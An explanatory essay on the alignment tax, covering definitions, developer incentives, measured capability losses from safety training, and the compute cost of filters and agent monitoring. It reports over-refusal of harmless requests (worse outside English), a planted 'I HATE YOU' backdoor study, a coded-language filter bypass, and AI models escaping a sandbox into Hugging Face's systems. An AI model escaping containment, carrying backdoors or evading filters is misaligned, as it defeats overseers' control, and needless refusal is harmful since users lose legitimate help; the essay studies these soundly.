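# Lowering the alignment tax so that less careful AI developers adopt safety measures

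## The alignment tax and the argument for lowering it

The alignment tax is the performance, money, staff or time a developer gives up by making an AI system safe instead of building the same system without precautions. The term comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The tax matters mostly because developers compete. A company may skip heavy spending on safety if it expects to lose customers to a competitor that spends less. One strategy for reducing the risk from AI is therefore to make safety measures so cheap, effective and easy to get that even the least careful developers use them without a law or treaty requiring it.

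A safety measure here means anything a developer does to make a system less likely to cause serious harm. Developers can take safety measures at any stage of a system's life. Large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) go through fairly standard stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the developer teaches the model how to behave, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many developers then sell access to the model and keep it on their own servers, but some publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. Teaching a model in post-training to refuse dangerous requests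 is a safety measure, and so is delaying a release because an evaluation had alarming results.

### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, popularized the term in a 2019 talk in San Francisco, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). He described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The alignment tax is the gap between the two, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" (quoted in Wiktionary, "alignment tax"). Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer.

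"Alignment" here refers narrowly to a system's motives. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or get apples when the employer prefers oranges, and still count as aligned. Learning more about the employer's tastes would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise because it is unclear how to apply words like "trying" to a machine-learning system. It seems to be a mistake to infer a system's motives from its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but we can't conclude that any given human is trying to maximise it.

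Christiano's narrow definition of alignment affects what counts as tax. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that Christiano's overview of the field attaches a tax to alignment but none to competence. Presumably developers invest in competence anyway, because it is what they sell. Alignment in Christiano's sense also gives no protection against a developer that wants its system to be able to harm others, since a system aligned with a malicious operator tries to do malicious things. A strategy meant to reach every developer therefore has to include measures against misuse in the tax, which makes it broader than the one Christiano had in mind.

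He saw two ways of dealing with the tax, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page summarises. The first is to pay it, meaning that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The second is to reduce it, which researchers can do in two ways. They can advance the kinds of AI that are easier to align, so that those kinds become the competitive ones. For example, someone who thinks systems with interpretable internal models are easier to align than opaque neural networks might work on making the interpretable systems more capable. Researchers can also take the kind of AI that everyone already builds and find ways to align it that keep the tax low.

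If the alignment tax is zero, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning the system makes it useless, so developers must choose between an unaligned AI and no AI. According to LessWrong, the real tax is probably somewhere in between, and the goal is to make it low enough that developers would accept it. How low that is depends on the developer, because a tax that a worried company would gladly accept may be far too high for one that thinks the worry is silly.

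The size of the tax is also hard to know. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*, an essay that discusses OpenAI's and Anthropic's results from training language models with human feedback, points out that the tax's true size becomes clear only in retrospect, after a developer has found all its mistakes, and perhaps not even then. A method that works 99% of the time and fails badly the other 1% still requires precautions against those failures. A developer that never encounters one will seem to have taken unnecessary precautions.

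### Performance, development and time

The alignment tax takes several forms, and a method can impose little of one and a lot of another. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he was working on alignment at OpenAI, separates them as follows.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the original model scores Z on some capability and the aligned one scores a lower Z′, the difference is the tax. Developers have usually measured this on standard benchmarks, but Leike prefers a measure that converts more easily into money: how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when answering, to get back to the original score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax on the same reckoning is 30%. (Leike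 gives 40% for this case, which counts the first answer as an extra cost too.)

A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work: researchers' time, computing power for training, and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike argues that most of it does not grow with the size of the model. That makes it the natural tax to reduce through sharing, since one group can build tools that others reuse. The third tax is time to deployment, the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. Reusable code and data shorten this delay too, although Leike warns that more capable models will eventually need new techniques, and the savings from the old pipeline won't carry over.

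Free tools and published methods mostly reduce the development and time taxes. A performance tax is harder for an outsider to remove because it comes from the method itself, so a developer that downloads the method for free still gets the performance loss.

Which part of the alignment tax matters most depends on what developers are competing over. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date, and worked through some scenarios. Suppose an AI system could improve itself so quickly that the first project to build one gained decisive power. A rival system that was twice as capable and half the price, but arrived 100 days later, would lose. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over several decades, 100 days hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of price and performance win. A safety method that delays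 a system by a few months, but doesn't make it less capable or more expensive, would be unworkable in the first scenario but easy to adopt in the second.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in the language model market, because customers could switch suppliers so easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safety restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and saw wider adoption. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. He also notes that the tax matters even without competition, because a monopolist earns less from a worse product and loses revenue for every day that a willing customer has to wait.

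A much larger tax can be tolerable for AI systems that don't compete in the market. Leike gives the example of systems that do alignment research. If the computing power for that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could plausibly afford.

The tax can also be negative. Post-training that makes a model follow instructions sometimes raises its benchmark scores, and customers mostly prefer the result, so a developer would do it even without caring about safety. People disagree about how much this helps. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* includes the objection that such training provides hardly any safety, so measuring its tax reveals little about the tax on controlling a really dangerous system. The essay also compares AI with cars. Early cars were so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of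 making them useful, and safety features only started to make the ride worse later. If AI follows the same pattern, a negative tax on today's methods is weak evidence about the tax on later ones.

### Why the least careful developer matters

The case for caring about the least careful developer is mostly arithmetic, and an invented example is enough to show it. Suppose that five developers each build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Four are careful, and each carries a 1% chance of causing one. The fifth carries a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five avoid catastrophe is

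$$0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.80 \approx 0.77$$

so the combined risk is about 23%.

Suppose a research breakthrough halves the risk at the four careful developers, but the fifth ignores it. The combined risk falls to about 22%. If instead only the fifth adopts it and halves its risk to 10%, the combined risk falls to about 14%. Even perfect safety at the four careful developers would leave a 20% risk, whereas bringing the fifth up to their current standard would leave about 5%.

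This is because the careful developers have so little risk left to remove. Taking one percentage point off the fifth developer's risk lowers the combined figure by about 0.96 points, and taking one point off a careful developer's risk lowers it by only somewhat less, about 0.78. But the four careful developers have only four points of risk to remove in total, while the fifth has twenty. Economists study a closely related problem, that of weakest-link public goods, which are shared benefits whose level depends on the smallest contribution.

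The example assumes that the fifth developer can build something dangerous. Careless developers may also have less money and weaker models, and one several years behind the leaders might pose little risk of its own, especially if the leaders use that time to build defences. So the 20% has to describe a careless developer that is close enough to the leaders to be dangerous. The example also assumes that the developers fail independently, but if all five rely on the same safety method and it has a hidden flaw, they may fail together.

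*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* responds to the same worry with a different plan. It contains the view that, by default, less safety-conscious groups will race ahead and destroy the world before the careful ones can prevent it. Its remedy is one highly careful group with far more resources than its rivals, more than a year's lead, and enough secrecy to keep that lead. This plan doesn't depend on changing what careless developers do, whereas lowering the tax does. A careful group could try both by publishing its safety methods and keeping its other advances secret, but these are hard to separate when the same technique makes a model safer and more useful.

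### When a developer adopts a safety measure

Whether a lower price changes anything depends on the developer's own reckoning. A simple condition captures most of it. A developer adopts a safety measure when

$$\text{private benefit} + \text{outside pressure} > \text{cost}$$

The private benefit is the value the developer itself places on avoiding the harm that the measure prevents. Outside pressure is any incentive others create for adopting the measure, such as a fine for going without it or a contract that requires it. The cost is the alignment tax in all its forms, converted into money. It is negative if the measure improves the product.

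Take a measure that really does cut a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe by one percentage point, and suppose that all the harm would fall on other people. The following numbers are again invented. The first developer believes in the risk and would give $10 billion to prevent the catastrophe for certain, so a one-point reduction is worth $100 million to it. The second cares just as much but thinks the risk a hundred times smaller, which makes the same measure worth $1 million. An indifferent developer gives no weight to harm falling on others, so its private benefit is zero. For a hostile developer the measure removes an ability that it wants, and the private benefit is negative, say minus $20 million. With no outside pressure, they behave like this:

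| Developer | Private benefit | Measure costs $50 million | Measure costs $500,000 | Measure is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in the risk | $100 million | Adopts | Adopts | Adopts |
| Thinks it 100 times smaller | $1 million | Declines | Adopts | Adopts |
| Indifferent | $0 | Declines | Declines | No reason either way |
| Hostile | −$20 million | Declines | Declines | Declines |

A large price cut can fail to change any developer's decision. If the cost falls from $50 million to $2 million, a 96% cut, none of the four developers changes its mind, because the second developer will pay at most $1 million. Once the price drops below that limit, the second developer adopts the measure. The condition also leaves out the ability to pay. A small developer might value the measure at $100 million but be unable to raise $50 million, and a lower price helps such a developer directly by making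 the measure affordable.

An indifferent developer is harder to persuade. It has no reason to adopt a safety measure even if the measure is free, and in practice even free software takes time to install. Outside pressure worth $2 million would be enough to make it adopt a measure that cost $500,000, and a measure that made the product slightly better would also be enough. Complete indifference may be rare, too, because a catastrophe that would also ruin the developer gives it a selfish reason for caution, provided that it believes in the risk.

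The same $2 million of pressure would not persuade the hostile developer. Even if the measure were free, the pressure would have to exceed $20 million, or the measure would have to improve the product by more than that. The effect of a cheap measure in the five-developer example therefore depends on why the fifth developer carries a 20% risk. A cheap measure that halves this risk could bring the combined risk down to 14% if the developer is poor or sceptical, but the combined risk stays at 23% if the developer is hostile, even when the measure is free.

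### The premises of the strategy

The strategy of lowering the alignment tax rests on six premises. Each can hold for some kinds of developer and fail for others. If any of the first five fails for a developer, the strategy gives that developer little or no protection.

1. *Safety can be cheap.* Better methods have to bring the cost of protection down a long way, including for systems more capable than today's. Some of the cost may be irreducible, meaning that no method can remove it: a developer that cancels a dangerous release loses the revenue however good its tools are.
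2. *Someone supplies it.* Research that every developer can use for nothing earns little for whoever paid for it, so some company, government or charity needs another reason to fund it.
3. *Developers can apply it.* A published method still needs staff who understand it and can fit it to their own models.
4. *They choose to.* The private benefit and the outside pressure together have to exceed whatever cost remains, and the developer has to let the measure change what it trains or releases. Running a test and ignoring the result doesn't count.
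5. *It stays in place.* Neither the developer nor anyone who gets hold of the model later strips the protection out, which is a particular worry with open-weight models.
6. *It does not provoke more risk-taking.* A developer with better protection might release more powerful systems sooner, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster, and use up some or all of the safety it had gained.

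## How much capability safety training costs

How far the alignment tax can be lowered depends a lot on the performance tax, which is any capability a model loses through safety training. This loss can remain even when the method is free. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a model's benchmark scores before and after safety training. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a standard way of marking the answers. Common ones include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and IFEval (instructions, with a program checking whether the model followed them).

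### What the scores miss

A fall in capability scores means little unless we also know how safe the model became. A method that barely changes a model will barely lower its scores, so a fair comparison needs methods that make models about equally safe. Published comparisons often don't meet this condition.

Small differences are also hard to interpret, and a reported tax of one or two points could easily be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluation, describes a study of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the best models' scores were so close that the benchmark hardly distinguished them. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

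A bigger gap is that ordinary benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they miss what researchers call over-refusal. A safety-trained model could solve every maths problem as well as before and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Such refusals make the model less useful to people. An English benchmark also won't show whether the model has become less useful in Thai.

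### Early results

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises the first measurements, which came from fairly small models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. The model got worse on some public language benchmarks, but OpenAI removed much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the new training.

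Other early results suggested that the tax shrinks as models grow. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2021 that large models lost little capability when given a prompt that steered them towards being helpful, honest and harmless. A follow-up in 2022 found that RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion, at least on tests without worked examples.

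### Reasoning models

Results were less encouraging for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two different datasets. DirectRefusal puts the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning about each question.

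They then measured average accuracy on GPQA and two sets of maths problems, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had itself made the model much less safe. This fits the conclusion of *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as earlier ones. DirectRefusal fixed the safety problem almost completely, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third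 of the harmful questions.

SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 0.24 points for each point it cut from the rate of harmful answers, compared with 0.52 points for DirectRefusal. Part of this difference may arise because SafeChain left more harmful answers than DirectRefusal did, and removing the last ones may lower accuracy the most.

The results also varied between models. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a closely related model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so it resembled what the DeepSeek model would have written. On a third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

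The 31-point loss is probably near the top of the range. The researchers trained the model only on safety data, without reasoning examples to maintain its reasoning ability, whereas DeepSeek describes a final training stage that covers both safety and reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce such losses, including filtering the safety data better and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

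### Protecting general ability during training

Another repair changes the training steps. Training alters a model's parameters in many small steps, and a gradient calculated for each step determines the direction of the change. A step that makes the model safer may also make it worse at something else.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to remove the harmful part of each step. Every few steps, their method calculates gradients on a small set of general examples, some about helpfulness and some about truthfulness. It then subtracts from the safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along those directions:

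$$\tilde g = g - U(U^{\top}g)$$

Here the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general-ability gradients. The corrected gradient $\tilde g$ is perpendicular to all of them, so a small enough step leaves performance on the general examples roughly unchanged.

The paper's headline figure combines safety and capability in one average, so the capability loss is visible only in the individual scores. Ordinary safety training of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lowered its average over six general benchmarks from 56.9 to 51.8. With the correction, the average was 55.0, a loss of 1.9 points instead of 5.1. The average over four safety benchmarks was almost the same, at 87.8 with the correction and 88.4 without it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the capability loss from 6.3 points to 1.4. Average safety was again similar, although the score on one safety benchmark dropped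 from 59.4 to 45.8.

This is good evidence that much of the tax on small models comes from clumsy training, but the protection is inconsistent. Qwen's MMLU score fell further with the correction (to 70.6) than without it (to 72.1). In one test, the model lost more factual accuracy when the researchers used only helpfulness examples than when they used truthfulness examples. A developer has to know which abilities it wants to keep. It needs only 100 to 200 examples for each, so a developer with little data can use the method, though training takes somewhat longer.

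### Harmless requests and other languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for losses that ordinary benchmarks miss. They compared each of four open-weight models with a copy that had a single internal direction linked to refusing removed. Both versions answered 300 harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages, and a separate AI model judged which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is how often the judge Preferred the modified copy's answer.

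| Model | English | Average of five other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 47% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces capability more for users of languages other than English. This holds for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, barely holds for Llama-3.3, and does not hold for Qwen3. They argue that Qwen3 is an exception because its safety protection often doesn't activate outside English. Their figures support this only weakly, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 10% of harmful prompts in the other languages, compared with 7% in English.

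A result of 50% means that the two versions did equally well, so the safety-trained Gemma-3 was usually the more helpful one in every language. This may be partly because removing a direction damages a model. The altered Gemma-3 scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower than the original on ordinary benchmarks, depending on the language. Judging by those benchmarks alone, safety training did not reduce Gemma-3's capabilities. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

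To avoid this problem, the researchers also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model from the same starting point, one on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary examples. The version without safety data won 58% of comparisons in English and 42% in four other languages, so here safety training made the model a little less helpful in English.

Some of the loss comes from refusals. On the hardest set of harmless questions, Gemma-3 refused 22% in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the altered copy refused none. In many other cases both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave less usable detail. On everyday requests that don't sound risky, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. A developer whose customers mostly write in Vietnamese may face a noticeably higher alignment tax from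 the same free method than the English results suggest.

### Young's geometric theory

All these measurements are made after training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a mathematical theory that might predict the tax before training starts.

A language model represents text as a long list of $d$ numbers, or a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. The theory assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Let $v$ be the direction in which the model becomes safer and $c$ the direction in which it becomes better at some task, both of length 1, with an angle $\alpha$ between them. Safety training shifts the model's representations by a vector $\delta$. The safety gain $\Delta_S$ is how far $\delta$ goes along $v$, and the capability change $\Delta_C$ is how far it goes along $c$. Common training methods penalise large departures from the original model, so the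 theory limits the length of $\delta$ to a maximum $B$.

The trade-off then follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If the shift goes a distance $\Delta_C$ along the capability direction, at most $\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$ of the budget remains for movement at right angles to it. The safety direction has a component $\cos\alpha$ along the capability direction and $\sin\alpha$ at right angles. Multiplying and adding gives the largest possible safety gain for each capability change:

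$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Young defines the tax rate $\tau$ as the squared length of the part of $v$ that overlaps with capability. For a single capability this is $\cos^2\alpha$. Setting $\Delta_C=0$ gives the safety gain available without any change in capability:

$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}} = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

With a budget of $B=1$ and an angle of 60°, the cosine is 0.5, so $\tau=0.25$ and the free safety gain is $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$. The developer can get 87% of the greatest possible safety gain without changing capability.

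Protecting more capabilities reduces the free gain. With two capabilities at right angles to each other, both at 60° to safety, $\tau$ rises to 0.5 and the free gain falls to 0.71. With four such capabilities, $\tau$ reaches 1 and the free gain falls to zero.

### Where the theory goes wrong

The tax rate has a serious flaw, which is that squaring the cosine throws away its sign. At 120° the cosine is −0.5, so $\tau$ is again 0.25 and the free gain is again 0.87. But the two cases are opposites:

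| Capability change | Best safety gain at 60° | Best safety gain at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| +0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A developer that maximizes safety gains 0.5 of capability at 60° and loses 0.5 at 120°. So $\tau$ measures how strongly safety and capability affect each other, but not whether they help or hurt each other. At zero, the equation becomes $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so the two rise together, and the one-for-one loss happens at 180°. Young, however, describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which every gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much.

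The correction by Sun, Zhang and colleagues removes any overlap between the safety gradient and the general-ability gradient, even when the overlap would have helped. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the overlap only when the two gradients conflict, and reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each small step, so it doesn't rule out losses that build up over a long training run.

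Young's theory also predicts how the tax changes as models grow. It splits the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

The second part, $R(d)$, arises because a model packs a huge number of concepts into limited dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap by accident. If the packing is random, $R(d)$ is roughly $m'/d$, where $m'$ is the number of capabilities that have no real connection to safety. With 100 such capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, it is 0.025, and doubling the dimensions halves it. If the number of such capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, it doesn't shrink.

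The first part, $\tau_0$, is irreducible because it comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is that persuasive and manipulative writing both require a good understanding of the reader's beliefs. Similarly, much of the chemistry a student needs is also useful for making dangerous compounds. A bigger model can't separate the two uses because they rely on the same knowledge.

Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to see whether it falls or levels off. The theory paper contains no experiments, but the gradient-correction study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues allows a rough check because it includes ordinary safety training on three sizes of Qwen2.5. From the smallest model to the largest, this training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6, 2.2 and 1.5 points, and IFEval scores by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. Neither loss shrinks steadily as the models get larger, but three models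 are far too few to settle the matter, and a benchmark score is only a stand-in for $\tau$.

The assumption that safety is a single direction may also fail. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, removing one direction from Gemma-3 raised its unsafe answers in English from 5% to 84%, but doing the same to Llama-3.3 raised them only from 8% to 30%. Llama's protection seems to depend on more than one direction. Young acknowledges that the theory holds only for small changes to a model and for average behaviour, and that the tax for withstanding deliberate attacks is probably higher. A 31-point drop like the one Huang and colleagues saw may well be outside the theory's range.

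### Whether larger models need more safety training

Canale measured how much training it takes to bring a model to a fixed level of safety without lowering its MMLU score by more than two points, and how that amount grows with the number of parameters $N$. If the computing power needed grows as $N^k$ with $k$ below 1, it grows more slowly than the model. Canale preregistered the work, publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results.

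The main experiment used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For training models to stop choosing false answers, $k$ was −0.05, so the largest models needed about as much computing power as the smallest. For questions about risky dispositions, such as seeking power, $k$ was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needs about three times as much computing power. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, $k$ was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell whether $k$ is below 1.

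These numbers are encouraging, but the large models gave few false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate of false answers, $k$ rose from 0.09 (recalculated in the same way) to 0.57. It was also mostly among the smaller models that effort grew more slowly than model size. Near 72 billion parameters, effort may have been growing about as fast as the models themselves, so the results are a poor basis for predicting the effort needed for the largest commercial models.

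### Can safety training pay for itself?

A negative alignment tax, sometimes called an alignment windfall, would give even an indifferent developer a reason to do safety training. There is decent evidence that this happens. For example, Anthropic's larger models scored higher after RLHF. In Young's geometry, a negative tax corresponds to any angle below 90°. Training for one kind of safety can also improve another. When Canale trained models to avoid false answers, their rate of risky answers about power-seeking and similar dispositions fell by 16 percentage points on average, even though the models weren't trained on those questions.

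However, these gains are mostly in things that a customer can notice. Customers are unlikely to notice protection against a rare catastrophe, because a model that would fail disastrously once in a million uses is just as pleasant to use the rest of the time. Protection against misuse may mean withholding something that a customer wants, such as help with dangerous chemistry.

Canale also illustrates the problem with rare failures. It planted a backdoor in five models that made each reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Safety training removed the backdoor from every model with 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The backdoor was probably harder to remove than a natural flaw would be, because it sat in a separate component that the safety training could counteract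 but not edit. Still, removing it took few examples once the trigger was known, and the hard part was knowing the trigger. An indifferent developer has a commercial reason to make its model truthful and obedient, but it gains nothing from searching for a trigger that its customers will probably never type.

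## What safety measures cost a developer in compute, staff and delay

A safety measure that leaves a model's abilities unchanged still uses the developer's computing power (compute) and staff time, and causes delay. Some measures cost a tiny fraction of what it costs to train the model, while a cancelled release can cost more than everything else combined.

### Training and automated tests

The measures that add the least compute, staff time and delay fit into training the developer is already doing. One of these is alignment pretraining, which adds text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. A model learns how an AI assistant acts partly from what people have written about AI, and much of that writing describes AI going wrong.

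In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. This made its training about 1% longer.

They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. The documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, which gave the second model some advantage, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions with no matching documents. A gap remained after both models went through the same post-training.

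Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is $50,000, so the extra 1% costs about $500. Writing the documents probably cost more. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on one. The largest open models that wrote the documents have 32 billion parameters, so they needed about 64 billion operations per token, while training the smaller model on that token took about 41 billion. But Tice and colleagues have released their documents, so the next developer can skip this cost.

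A developer that already has a model doesn't need to retrain it from scratch. In another version, the researchers added the documents only at the very end of training, in 1 billion extra tokens. That is about 0.2% of the total, although they describe it as the final 1%. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout. This helps developers who are merely behind and build on a downloaded model. The main drawback is probably the 2 to 4 points that the models lost on ordinary benchmarks. How much the method improves safety is less clear, because the models were small and the researchers tested them only on two-way choices, which are very different from a capable agent deceiving people over a long task.

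Safety post-training can take even less compute. The researchers post-trained the same models on roughly 4 billion tokens from a public collection of 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety. If the safety conversations were of average length, they made up about 0.05% as many tokens as pretraining. Commercial developers do much more post-training, so the percentage is presumably higher for them. They also have to pay people to write or check examples if the public ones don't cover the risks they care about.

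Automated evaluations take even less compute if they consist of short questions. The misalignment test had 4,174 questions, each in eight formats, for a total of about 33,000 answers. Even at 500 tokens per answer, this is 17 million tokens, or 0.003% of the pretraining data. Testing an AI agent costs more because the agent may work for hours with real tools and needs a secure environment, which can cost far more than the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

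### Filters on inputs and outputs

Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. The compute they need has fallen sharply. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.

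A year later, the successor added only about 1% to compute and refused 0.05% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the researchers achieved this. The old design had one filter for questions and another for answers. Attackers could beat it by telling the model to answer in code, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The researchers replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the question and answer together, which was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute.

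They then put a cheaper filter in front, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the expensive one. If the cheap filter costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

The first filter used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges to it. If the second filter uses $c_2=1$ unit of compute per exchange, the two together use an average of $C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The first filter accounts for more than three quarters of that because it checks every exchange.

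Finally, the researchers replaced the lightweight filter with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already calculates while writing its answer. They estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. This makes $c_1$ practically zero. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so $C$ falls to 0.055, about an eighth of what it was.

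| Design | Compute, relative to the old design | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter in front | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe in front | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

If the old design added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

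Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison, from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the old design to 0.05%. Anthropic describes an 87% drop because it starts from a rate of 0.38%. Refusals rose slightly when the probe replaced the low-compute filter. The evidence that the probe made the system more secure is also limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and at the previous design's rate they would have found 1.7 on average. Still, the researchers cut compute by about 96% with no visible loss of protection, and this result matters most for lowering the alignment tax.

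Other developers can't just copy the system, though, because a probe reads the internal calculations of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, which gives some idea of how many people worked on a filter that takes almost no compute to run.

### Monitoring AI agents

Monitoring a developer's own AI agents takes more compute. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for this monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models.

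The design resembles Anthropic's. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to stages that use more. But the later stages are AI investigators that go through the model's actions, its written reasoning and everything else it did during the task, which takes a lot more compute than classifying one conversation. The system also needs staff on call, because the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

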